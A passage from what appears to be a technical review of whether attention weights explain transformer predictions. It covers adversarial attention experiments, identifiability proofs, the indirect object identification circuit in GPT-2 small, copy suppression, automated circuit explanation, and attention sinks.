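| BiLSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
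| Simple model, own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, weights from an adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM, own weights | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |

The uniform-weights baseline checks whether a task needs attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the BiLSTM with every word's weight fixed at the same value. On two tasks, one using newsgroup text and the other news articles, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped both. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". If a model hardly uses its attention layer, it is not surprising that scrambling the weights can have no effect.

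Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much attention weights vary without adversarial training. The weights barely changed on SST but changed a lot on diabetes notes with a negative label, which makes the adversarial weights for those notes look less remarkable.

In the test with frozen weights, a simple model reads each word in isolation and averages its results using weights from elsewhere. It did better with the BiLSTM's weights than when it learned its own, and on three of the four tasks it did worst with uniform or adversarial weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the BiLSTM's weights capture something real about which words matter. That seems right, but weights can be useful to a second model without faithfully explaining what the first one does. For example, a person's list of emotional words might help the simple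 model just as much.

Finally, they trained an entire BiLSTM to imitate the original model's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, the training minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a marks the adversarial model, b the original, and KL is another measure of the distance between two sets of weights. A larger λ puts more emphasis on different attention. Because one set of parameters has to work for every text, this is much harder than Jain and Wallace's search, and for a given distance in attention the predictions changed more.

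Even so, the adversarial training worked rather well. Wiegreffe and Pinter highlight models whose attention weights have an average JSD of 0.41 to 0.51 from the original's, with F1 scores about as good as before. Their appendix contains more extreme ones. On IMDB, an adversarial model reached a JSD of 0.615, not far from the maximum of 0.69, and its F1 score of 0.905 matched the original's. On SST, another reached 0.623, and its F1 score fell by less than 0.02. Performance dropped a lot at that distance only on the diabetes notes.

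These are the same adversarial models whose weights worked poorly in the simple model. On IMDB, the adversarial BiLSTM scored 0.905 with its own weights, while the simple model scored 0.700 with them, probably because the BiLSTM had learned to carry the review's sentiment into the vectors of whatever words it attended to. Its weights would then show where it collected the information but not which words supplied it. That would support Jain and Wallace's argument about words, even though the full model did depend on those weights.

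Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that people who show an attention map offer it as *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, and that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. This is clearly right for plausible explanations, since two different stories can both make sense to a reader. The argument is weaker for faithful explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that their adversarial results should give pause to anyone looking for the one true account of how a model links input to output.

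A defence of attention weights as merely plausible explanations can still fail, because it depends on how people respond to them. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) reports a study by Akula and Zhu in which explanations that used attention did not increase people's trust compared with explanations that did not.

### From one attention layer to 144 heads

Several differences between these classifiers and GPT-2 small affect how much of this carries over.

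The most important difference between a BiLSTM and GPT-2 small is that a BiLSTM can pass information between words without attention, which is why it still performs well with uniform weights. GPT-2 small has no other channel between positions, so it would probably do far worse if every head averaged all earlier positions. The objection that a model may not need its attention is therefore much weaker for the 144 heads taken together, though any single head could still be dispensable.

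The objection about mixing does apply to GPT-2, except in the first layer, where no mixing has happened yet. That layer resembles Jain and Wallace's simpler model, in which attention agreed fairly well with gradients. The link between an attention map and individual words probably weakens in later layers, but these studies don't show by how much.

GPT-2 small also has a much larger output, with 50,257 probabilities. Changing 179 attention weights while keeping one probability fixed is easy, but keeping all 50,257 fixed is harder. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that randomly shuffling the weights had more effect on the questions about CNN articles, the most open-ended of the tasks. Serrano and Smith warn that their method would not transfer easily to language models, since almost any change might flip the choice of next word. They add that attention with several heads per layer could behave differently.

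Changing the attention weights in GPT-2's third layer also changes the inputs and attention weights of later heads, whereas in a classifier with one attention layer it affects only a single average just before the output. Experiments that change attention inside GPT-2 have to account for these later changes, but they are better evidence about the model than any analogy with a BiLSTM.

### Why a head's output may not determine its weights

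There is a mathematical version of the case against attention that applies to transformers directly. Suppose a head reads three positions, and each value vector is a single number: 1, 2 and 3. With weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), the head's output is

0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2

With weights of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), it is

0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2

Someone who saw the first map would think the middle word mattered least, and someone who saw the second would think it mattered most. Infinitely many other maps give the same output, because adding t to the first and third weights and subtracting 2t from the second changes neither the total nor the output. The middle word's weight can be anything from 0 to 1.

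In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove the general result that different attention weights can produce the same output. If a head reads n positions and its value vectors have d numbers each, a change in the weights must satisfy d equations to keep the output the same, and one more to keep the weights' total at 1. That leaves at least n − d − 1 independent directions in which the weights can move. Because the softmax makes every weight positive, the weights can always move a small distance in any of these directions without becoming negative.

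"On Identifiability in Transformers" tested BERT, but its argument also applies to GPT-2, whose heads have 64-number value vectors. Once a position can attend to at least 66 positions, including itself, more than one set of attention weights is certain to give the same head output. At the last position of a full 1,024-token prompt, the weights can change in at least 959 independent directions without changing that output. The first 65 positions have no such guarantee, because the causal mask limits them to attending to at most 65 positions.

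The test sentence about Mary and John has only 14 tokens. Unless its value vectors happen to be linearly dependent, only one set of weights produces a given head's output. Brunner and colleagues' result therefore does not apply to much of the research on GPT-2 small, which uses prompts this short.

On short prompts, attention weights can still be non-unique in a weaker sense. A head's direct contribution to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is one number. With 14 positions, the weights can vary in twelve independent directions without changing that number or their sum. But varying them this way changes the head's output vector, which might affect later layers.

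Long prompts also vary in how far a head's weights can change without changing its output. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, the other weights are close to zero and can't fall much further. If that weight is exactly 1, an alternative exists only if the value vector at that position is a weighted average of the value vectors at the other positions. So the theorem guarantees that other weights exist, but for a sharply focused head they may be close to the real ones.

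Brunner and colleagues suggest replacing raw weights with *effective attention*, which removes the part of the weights that cancels in the sum. In the example above, both sets of weights reduce to (1/7, 2/7, 3/7). These numbers still give an output of 2, but they add up to 6/7 instead of 1, and in larger cases some can be negative. In BERT, effective and raw attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and differed more as texts grew longer. With effective attention, a well-known peak on BERT's separator token in the middle layers disappeared. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

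Effective attention depends only on the head's output and the value vectors, though, so it cannot distinguish between two heads that attend to different places but produce the same result. The raw weights are better for finding out where a head read from.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, raise the separate objection that a head can't produce every possible set of weights, because it computes them from queries and keys of limited length (64 numbers in a standard transformer). For each film review in a set ranging from 66 to 128 tokens, they generated 1,000 alternative sets of weights that met Brunner and colleagues' conditions. Queries and keys of 64 numbers could not have produced any of them. Because the alternatives were a random sample, this result is not a proof, and they still regard the weights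 as potentially non-unique.

In GPT-2 small, with the keys of a prompt fixed, a head's weights at one position depend on a query of 64 numbers. Matching a given output imposes 64 conditions. This rough count also suggests that there are at most isolated alternative sets of weights, not the continuous range that the theorem allows.

### Do other possible weights make the real ones irrelevant?

Even if different weights would give the same prediction, the weights in the attention map are the ones GPT-2 used. Similarly, a calculator that multiplied 3 by 4 did not multiply 2 by 6, although both give 12.

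The actual weights also make a difference that a single output can't reveal. Return to the values 1, 2 and 3, and suppose the middle one changes from 2 to 5 while the weights stay the same. The head with weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) now outputs 2.6. The head with weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) outputs 4.4. The two agreed on the original text, yet one is far more sensitive to the middle word. An observer who knows the real weights can predict this, and one who knows only the output and the values can't. (In GPT-2 a new word would usually change the weights as well, so the prediction would be approximate.)

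The adversarial experiments undermine the inference that the model made a prediction because it attended to a particular word, meaning that it would have predicted something else had it attended elsewhere. An attention map contains no evidence about whether this is true. The claim is badly wrong for the film review but right for the positive diabetes cases.

The low correlations with leave-one-out scores are probably the more serious problem, because they don't depend on weights that the model would never produce and Wiegreffe and Pinter did not dispute them. Measurements on language models are needed to establish whether the correlations are low there too.

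### What the formulas add

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, approach the dispute by calculating what different explanation methods would report for the same model. Their model is a cut-down transformer with one layer of attention heads and a final linear layer that classifies a text as positive or negative. For a model with one head, the gradient with respect to word t is:

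gradient = αₜ × [W_Vᵀ Wₗᵀ + (1/√d) · Wₗ(vₜ − v̄) · W_Kᵀ q]

Wₗ is the final layer, v̄ is the weighted average of the value vectors, d is the length of the query q, and a superscript T marks a transposed matrix. The two bracketed terms are the effects through the value and through the key, which Xu and colleagues later followed through many layers. The weight αₜ multiplies both terms, which explains why attention and gradients correlate to some extent in such a simple model. But both terms also contain Wₗ, which an attention map leaves out.

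Lopardo and colleagues made the same calculation for LIME, a popular method that removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the changes in the output. For a long text without repeated words, and again with one head, the score for a word is approximately

1.5 × Wₗ(αₜvₜ − α′ₜv′ₜ)

where the primes mark the weight and value that a placeholder token would have in the same position. If the final layer ignores a word's value vector, so that Wₗvₜ is zero, the word's own weight drops out of the formula, however large it is. Lopardo and colleagues count this in LIME's favour. The score is also near zero if the word contributes about as much as the placeholder would, so the choice of placeholder matters.

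The formulas also show that attention weights have no sign. In one example, a negative word such as "questionable" can score high on attention, but only LIME and one gradient method mark it as counting against a positive verdict. Averaging the weights over heads, or taking the largest, ranked "popular" first, and no other method did.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful explanations than attention weights alone. They caution that the analysis may not extend to deeper models, and GPT-2 small has eleven more layers than the model they analyzed, with an MLP in each. Their formulas still use the attention weights, however. The LIME formula multiplies the weight by the value vector and then by the layer that receives the result, and a researcher can look up the corresponding matrices for every head in GPT-2.

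### Later judgments of the exchange

Reviewers have not settled the debate. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention is a partial but valuable signal that can suggest hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervening on the model. They credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with arguing that such interventions are necessary. That goes beyond Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper, which says that whether attention is an explanation depends on the kind of explanation one wants, plausible or faithful.

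Other papers still describe the question as open. *There is More to Attention* (2025), a study of image models, mentions an ongoing debate and cites a 2022 review by Bibal and colleagues for the view that attention can be one explanation but not the only one. *Concept Graph Convolutions* says it is contested whether attention provides valid explanations at all.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) also calls the matter contested, and notes that the studies on both sides mostly tested classifiers and relied mainly on how sensitive the outputs were to changes. Its own experiments intervene on the attention of models that predict the next token, including GPT-2 small.

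## The case for joining attention maps to tests of what heads do

Researchers who study circuits accept part of each argument. A *circuit* is a set of model components that together carry out a task, such as choosing between "Mary" and "John". To say what a head does in a circuit, these researchers want three pieces of evidence. The attention map shows where the head reads. The matrix product W_V W_O determines what it then writes. Only an intervention, such as patching, can show whether the prediction depends on what the head writes. The attention map is at best a source of guesses about the second and third pieces.

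In the best-known example of this approach, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes the test sentence about Mary and John. They call the task *indirect object identification*, because the missing name is the indirect object of "gave". Their circuit has 26 attention heads (the paper lists 26, but the abstract on the ICLR conference website gives 28). They number layers and heads from 0, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

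### Path patching

In ordinary patching, everything after the patched head can change too. If the prediction changes, the head mattered, but it may have affected the logits directly or through later heads. Wang and colleagues developed *path patching* to separate these two cases. It measures the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver, which can be the final residual stream or the queries, keys or values of a later head.

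Suppose the sender is head 8.6 and the receiver is the query of head 9.9 at the last position.

1. Run the model on the sentence about Mary and John, and again on the version with three unrelated names (Anna, Tom and Peter). Save every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again and hold every head at its saved output, except for head 8.6, which gets its output from the other sentence. The MLPs and layer normalisation compute as usual.
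3. Save the query that head 9.9 would have computed in this run. Because the other heads couldn't respond, head 8.6 can have changed that query only directly or through MLPs.
4. Run the original sentence once more with nothing held fixed, and insert the saved query into head 9.9. Everything after that point responds normally.
5. Compare the logit difference with the model's usual one.

Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. A large fall means this path carries information necessary for choosing the right name.

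In "Interpretability in the Wild", Wang et al. began at the logits and worked backwards, first finding the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. They looked at a head's attention map only after path patching had shown that the head mattered. In his gender bias example, Vig instead picked a head because its map looked relevant.

### The heads that write a name

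Path patching to the logits produced large falls for three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. As a defender of attention maps would hope, these heads attend from the last position to the indirect object ("Mary" in the test sentence), with an average weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads copy whatever name they attend to, and called them *name mover heads*.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested in two ways whether three heads copy the names they attend to. The first test compared the weight that a head gave to a name with how strongly its output pointed towards that name's logit, and found a correlation above 0.81 over 500 sentences. The second test did not use the real attention weights. It took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's W_V W_O as though the head attended only to that position, and checked which tokens had the highest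 logits. The name was in the top five in more than 95% of samples for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

For these heads and sentences, the naive reading of the attention map is right. The heads attend to "Mary" and write "Mary", and the prediction depends on what they write. This supports attention maps better than any of the corpus statistics do, but establishing it took two further experiments.

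In the same search, Wang and colleagues found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that *raised* the logit difference when patched, and called them *negative name mover heads*. These heads attend to names as the name movers do, but they write in the opposite direction and so lower the score of the name they attend to. When the researchers reversed the sign in the copying test, the name was in the top five in 98% of samples, against 12% for an average head. Without the pair, the rest of the circuit reached a logit difference of 4.07, higher than the whole model's 3.56.

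Someone with only the maps would count all five heads in favour of "Mary". Lopardo and colleagues showed that attention weights in a one-layer classifier don't indicate whether a contribution is positive or negative. In GPT-2 small, that difference separates two kinds of head that do opposite things.

### The heads that steer the name movers

"John" occurs twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so something must make the name movers prefer "Mary". Wang and colleagues reasoned that "Mary" comes too early for its key to hold much information about the task, so they studied the name movers' queries at the last position. Path patching to those queries picked out heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four at once moved some of the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John". Wang and colleagues called these four heads *S-inhibition heads*, where S stands for the subject, "John".

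From the last position, these heads attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. Wang and colleagues found two signals in the heads' output. The *token signal* identifies the name that later heads should avoid, and the *position signal* identifies the place to avoid, which is where the first "John" stands, whatever name is there. The attention pattern most readily suggests the token signal, which is the smaller part of what these heads do.

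To separate the signals, they patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. Replacing the names at random, while keeping the pattern of repetition, preserves the position signal and scrambles the token signal. Swapping the first two names keeps "John" as the repeated name but moves his first appearance, which inverts the position signal. Making "Mary" the subject and "John" the indirect object inverts both. Combining these changes gives six cases, with the following logit differences:

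| Token signal | Correct position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these numbers fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is inverted. T is 1, 0 or −1 if the token signal is correct, random or inverted. The position signal counts for more than twice as much as the token signal. The average error is 7% of the usual logit difference.

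The −0.99 in the top row is evidence against reading the maps alone. The patched output there comes from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The second "John" is the same word at the same position as in the original, and the S-inhibition heads presumably attend to it about equally in both sentences (their average of 0.51 covers both orders of names). Yet patching in their output makes the model prefer "John". The difference lies in what earlier heads had stored at the second "John". Jain and Wallace suspected this kind of mixing between positions in their BiLSTM, and this intervention demonstrates it in GPT-2 small.

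Wang and colleagues don't know exactly how the model represents the position. Adding words to the start of the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56), so the signal probably records how far apart the two occurrences of "John" are.

### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from information that other heads write at the second "John". Path patching to the S-inhibition heads' values identified four main heads that write this information. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. Wang and colleagues call these *duplicate token heads*.

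The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". This is the usual pattern of an *induction head*, which Elhage and colleagues had described in toy models. When a text contains A B and later A again, an induction head at the second A attends to B and makes the model more likely to predict B. It relies on a *previous token head*, which has already recorded at B that the word before it was A. In GPT-2 small, heads 2.2 and 4.11 are the previous token heads. On sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once, heads 5.5 and 6.9 attended to the expected token and raised its logit, as ordinary induction heads do.

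In the test sentence, copying would produce "went", which doesn't fit after "gave a drink to". The heads matter here because their output also carries information about where the first "John" was. Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the positions had changed. The resulting drop in logit difference was at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. A head whose attention map joins "John" to "went" could therefore be copying "went" or signalling the position of the first "John".

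These tests are less thorough than those on the name movers. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce a position signal, and say they skipped some checks on the duplicate token heads for lack of time.

The table lists six of the seven classes, including three heads with fuzzier attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9). The last column gives the circuit's logit difference after Wang and colleagues removed all the heads in that class.

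| Class | Heads | Reads | Contribution | Circuit without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | First "John", from "went" | Records that "John" came before "went" | 1.31 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | First "John", from second "John" | Position of first "John" | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | "went", from second "John" | Position of first "John" | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Second "John", from "to" | Steers name movers away from "John" | 0.24 |
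| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "Mary", from "to" | Raises "Mary" | 2.11 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "Mary", from "to" | Lowers "Mary" | 4.07 |

The seventh class consists of eight *backup name movers*, which take over when the name movers are missing. This is probably why removing the name movers does so little damage. The last column is only a rough guide because it comes from an appendix in which the complete circuit appears to score 2.62, while the main text implies 3.10.

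### How much the circuit leaves out

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues switched off every head outside it. They also switched off the circuit's own heads at positions where those heads had no assigned role, leaving 1.1% of all head-position combinations active. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They call this score faithfulness.

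Tests of the circuit left all the MLPs running. In a separate test, switching off the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference, and switching off all the others together took it to −1.1. The circuit explains how information about the names moves between positions, which is the most that attention maps could show, but it doesn't explain the whole computation.

A high faithfulness score is also easier to get than readers might expect. A smaller circuit without the negative or backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit that Wang and colleagues defend. Leaving out heads that push in opposite directions can improve the score while making the explanation worse.

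Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the removal should affect both equally. It did when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, adding one head at a time to the removed set, they found sets for which the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The faithfulness score is also 87%, but this is a coincidence. One of these sets contains heads 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9, which come from three classes, and they could not interpret it. The model probably has other ways of doing the task that the circuit doesn't include.

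Even so, the circuit led to a correct prediction. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should make it favor the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues added a sentence in the middle, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice before the model's prediction. The model then scored the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% on the normal sentences. When the added sentence was about John, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. They admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

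Newer evidence supports the division into classes. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, argue that two heads with the same function should be interchangeable. In separate runs, they swapped the matrices that determine where each head reads and the matrices that determine what it writes, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a higher score means that heads resemble their own class more than other classes. The published classes scored 0.21, while random groups of the same heads averaged −0.28. The published classes' score is modest, but the test doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of an attention map.

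All of these results are averages over a narrow set of sentences, and small changes in wording can matter a lot. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 similar prompts with eight different objects. It failed on 93.3% of the prompts about "the keys" and on 7.5% of the rest. (They count a success only if the next word the model writes is the right name, so a failure needn't mean that it chose the other name.) They also found a pattern of activity in layer 8 that seemed to explain the failures, but when they removed it, accuracy on the "keys" prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. The pattern had looked like a cause because it was active on 42 of the 61 failed prompts but only 3 of the 239 successful ones, and because an automatic labelling tool had linked it to cryptographic keys, which suggested that the model was confusing two kinds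 of key. It accompanied the failures without causing them, or at least removing it was not enough to prevent them. An attention map can likewise show a pattern that accompanies a behaviour without causing it.

### Copy suppression in head 10.7

It is odd that training produces heads that lower the logit of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers let the model hedge, so that its loss is smaller when it is wrong. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text and found a more specific explanation.

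Earlier layers tend to predict words that have already appeared, so after "All's fair in love and", the residual stream favours "love" by layer 10. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this *copy suppression*. They sampled from the 5% of predictions on which the head had the greatest effect, and 80% of the sample fitted the description. In the test sentence about Mary and John, the repeated word that the earlier layers favour is correct, so the head lowers the logit of the right answer.

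Head 10.7 attends to "Mary" because the model is already predicting "Mary". People who see a heavy line to "Mary" on an attention map usually infer the reverse, that the model predicts "Mary" because it attended to her. McDougall and colleagues found that, on these sentences, the name movers control how strongly the negative heads act.

To test what the head writes, they calculated how it would change every token's logit if it attended to only one token. For 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head would lower the most. To test what the head reads, they gave it a query that represented a strong prediction of one token and compared that query with every token's key. The predicted token's own key was the best match for 95.7% of the vocabulary. The match was weaker when the query represented the token as an input word, so the head does not simply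 attend to repetitions of the current word.

These calculations use idealised inputs, so they also checked the account on real text. They stripped the head down to the two behaviours they had described. It could only lower the logit of a word it read from, and it could only read from the 5% of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. They replaced the rest of its output with averages and measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal, using a distance called KL divergence:

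effect explained = 1 − (distance with the stripped-down head) / (distance with the head's direct effect averaged out)

The result was 76.9%. With only the restriction on writing it was 81.1%, and with only the restriction on reading it was 95.2%.

This is an unusually complete account of one head, but it doesn't explain all of the attention map, because the stripped-down head still uses the model's real attention weights for the words it may read from. McDougall and colleagues say they can't predict exactly when copy suppression occurs or how strong it will be. They also found that the attention of negative heads depends partly on information other than the predicted word.

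### Heads with several jobs

One mechanism, copy suppression, explains several behaviours of head 10.7 that seem different. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives another example, from prompts that contradict a fact the model learned in training. The name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) push towards the prompt's version. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 push towards the fact, and account for almost 70% of all the contributions in that direction. Copy suppression lowers the word in the prompt, which helps the word from training, so these two heads help the right answer here even though they hurt it in the sentence about Mary and John.

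Other heads are harder to reduce to one description. Vig and Belinkov found that layer 11 head 2 attends from commas to place names. In Wang and colleagues' study it is a backup name mover, but an unhelpful one, because it attends more to the first "John" and its output mainly favours "John". Layer 10 head 10, which seemed to connect acronyms with the phrases they stand for, is another backup name mover and behaves much like the main ones. Perhaps both heads do something general, such as retrieving a relevant proper noun, but nobody can tell from the maps, because each set came from sentences that brought out only one use.

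Researchers can also give a head a simple label that doesn't fit its behavior. An earlier study classed head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small, as a previous token head. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received its largest weight only 42% of the time.

### Why a head attends where it does

Even a correct account of what a head reads and writes doesn't explain why the head attends where it does. Wang and colleagues found that the name movers attend to "Mary" because of the S-inhibition heads, but finding this took many runs on altered sentences, and they say they don't understand the attention of the S-inhibition heads themselves.

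Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, tried to answer the question from a single run. They start from the attention score, the number that goes into the softmax. For a query position i and a key position j, a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the score into 64 terms:

qᵢ · kⱼ = Σₖ σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ)(xⱼ · vₖ)

Here x is the residual stream at each position, adjusted for constants and layer normalisation, uₖ and vₖ are a pair of the head's directions, and σₖ is the strength of that pair. A term is large and positive when the residual stream has a large component along uₖ at position i and along vₖ at position j, and the two components have the same sign. Each pair of directions is therefore a possible reason for the head to attend from i to j.

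Usually only a few of the 64 terms matter. Franco and Crovella rank them and discard as noise the largest group that adds up to zero or less. This typically leaves 20 or fewer terms, and often only two or three. The S-inhibition head 8.6 uses about six. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mostly uses one. Head 3.0 uses many, which makes sense because it must detect any repeated word.

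The next step is to see which earlier heads wrote in those directions. Franco and Crovella did this on 256 prompts, working backwards from the three name movers to the first layer. When they compared earlier heads using whole residual streams, many seemed to contribute and the known connections were not visible. When they used only the selected directions, head 8.6 stood out as a source of the name movers' queries, as Wang and colleagues had found by path patching.

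The two studies agree only moderately on the full list of heads. Once filtered for the most frequent connections, Franco and Crovella's trace shared 52% of its heads with Wang and colleagues' circuit and recovered 69% of that circuit. Some of the extra heads may be real discoveries. Head 2.8, for example, attends to the verb and feeds into heads 4.11 and 8.6.

They also tested the connections by editing the residual stream. Subtracting a signal usually lowered the logit difference, and adding more of it raised the difference, although these edits typically changed the length of the residual vector by less than 1%. So the directions affect the prediction, and the method does more than describe the attention map.

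Franco and Crovella's method has large gaps. They trace a head only when it puts more than half its weight on one position, and they skip attention to the first token. They leave out the MLPs, which can also write the signals that later heads use. They also explain a position's attention score rather than its weight, which depends on how that score compares with the scores of all the other positions.

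Their later work deals with the last problem. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for features that cause a head to attend to a token. Their summary of that work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, describes the goal as finding the few earlier components, writing in a few directions, without which the head would not have attended to the token. To account for the softmax, they compare the head's score for one token with the average of its scores for the others. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) extends this by calculating the softmax exactly and searching for a small set of signals whose removal would push a chosen attention weight below a threshold. This work treats the attention map as something to explain rather than as an explanation, which seems right.

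### Putting the circuit into words

All this is far from the short explanation most people want from an attention map. Two papers from 2026 describe attempts to automate the last step, explaining the results of experiments on heads in plain English.

Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1, a large language model from Anthropic, tools for reading attention maps, patching activations and checking which tokens an internal state favours. They asked it to work out the role of each head in six known circuits, including the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small. Its descriptions often agreed with the published ones, but this was weak evidence because Claude could recite the Mary-and-John circuit's head numbers and roles without any experiments, evidently having learned them in training. It did use the experiments to some extent, since its performance dropped sharply when they replaced most of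 the results with noise. Still, the best-understood circuit in GPT-2 small is now a poor test for automated explanation because the answers are public.

In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, Mahale (2026) set out to explain single predictions using the circuit. Mahale patched every head on 50 prompts and kept the six with the largest effects, which together accounted for 61.4% of the logit difference. A language model then used the data on those heads to write a sentence or two about each prediction.

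The results are much weaker than the title suggests. Mahale scores an explanation on *sufficiency*, the share of the logit difference that the cited heads account for, and on *comprehensiveness*, the share that disappears when those heads are ablated. An F1 score combines the two.

| How the six heads were chosen | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | 100% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
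| Attention patterns | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |
| At random | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |

Mahale emphasises the advantage over attention patterns, but six random heads did almost as well overall, and ablating the random heads did slightly more damage than ablating the chosen six. It is also unclear how six heads that account for 61.4% of the logit difference can have a sufficiency of 100% on every prompt. The low comprehensiveness is easier to understand because the model has backup heads, but this means the explanations name heads that the model could largely do without.

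Mahale also reports that the language model's explanations scored 99% for quality, against 60% for a fixed template. The score comes from a checklist that gives points for mentioning specific heads, attention percentages, the predicted word and both names. The template contained no percentages and never named the subject, so it could not have scored more than 60%. No human readers judged whether either kind of explanation helped them.

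Mahale's printed example explains the prediction by saying that head 9.9 puts 66.5% of its attention on "Mary" and 7.0% on "John". It doesn't mention that the head copies the name it attends to, or that other heads directed its attention away from "John", although two of the six selected heads are S-inhibition heads. Despite the patching, the explanation describes only an attention map. A similar sentence could describe head 10.7, which also attends to "Mary" but lowers her score.

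## Does a large attention weight mean a large contribution?

Vig and Belinkov found that an average of 57% of the attention in GPT-2 small goes to the first token of the text, whatever that token is, and that the share exceeds 97% in some heads. They set this attention aside in their study and called it *null attention*, because heads seemed to attend to the first token when nothing elsewhere was relevant. Other researchers call a token that attracts attention in this way an *attention sink*. If a large weight meant a large contribution, most of the heads' output would come from the first word of the text, such as "When" in the sentence about Mary and John.

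The softmax is part of the reason, because it makes a head's weights add up to 1, so the head can't give every position zero weight. It can still write almost nothing by attending mostly to a position with a short value vector. Suppose one value vector has length 1 and all the others have length 10. A head that puts 0.97 of its weight on the short one writes an output no longer than 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 = 1.27, whereas putting all its weight on one of the others would give an output of length 10. On this account, null attention has almost no effect, but only if the first token's value vector is short.

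### Where GPT-2's null attention comes from

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how GPT-2 small comes to favour the first position. The study used 300 pieces of ordinary text, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. In the fourth to eleventh of the model's 12 layers, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position an average attention weight of 0.563.

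The explanation starts with the *query bias*, a fixed vector that each head in GPT-2 adds to every query. Its dot product with the key at position j raises or lowers the score of j by the same amount for every word that might attend to it. This amount is much larger for the first position than for the others.

It is large because the first MLP turns the vector that marks the first position into a signal with values more than 15 standard deviations from the mean in three of its 768 coordinates. The keys and query biases of later layers respond strongly to those coordinates. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part of this account by changing the model as it ran.

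| Change to the model | Average weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Erase the first token's own vector but keep its position vector | 0.561 |
| Give the first position the second position's vector | 0.017 |
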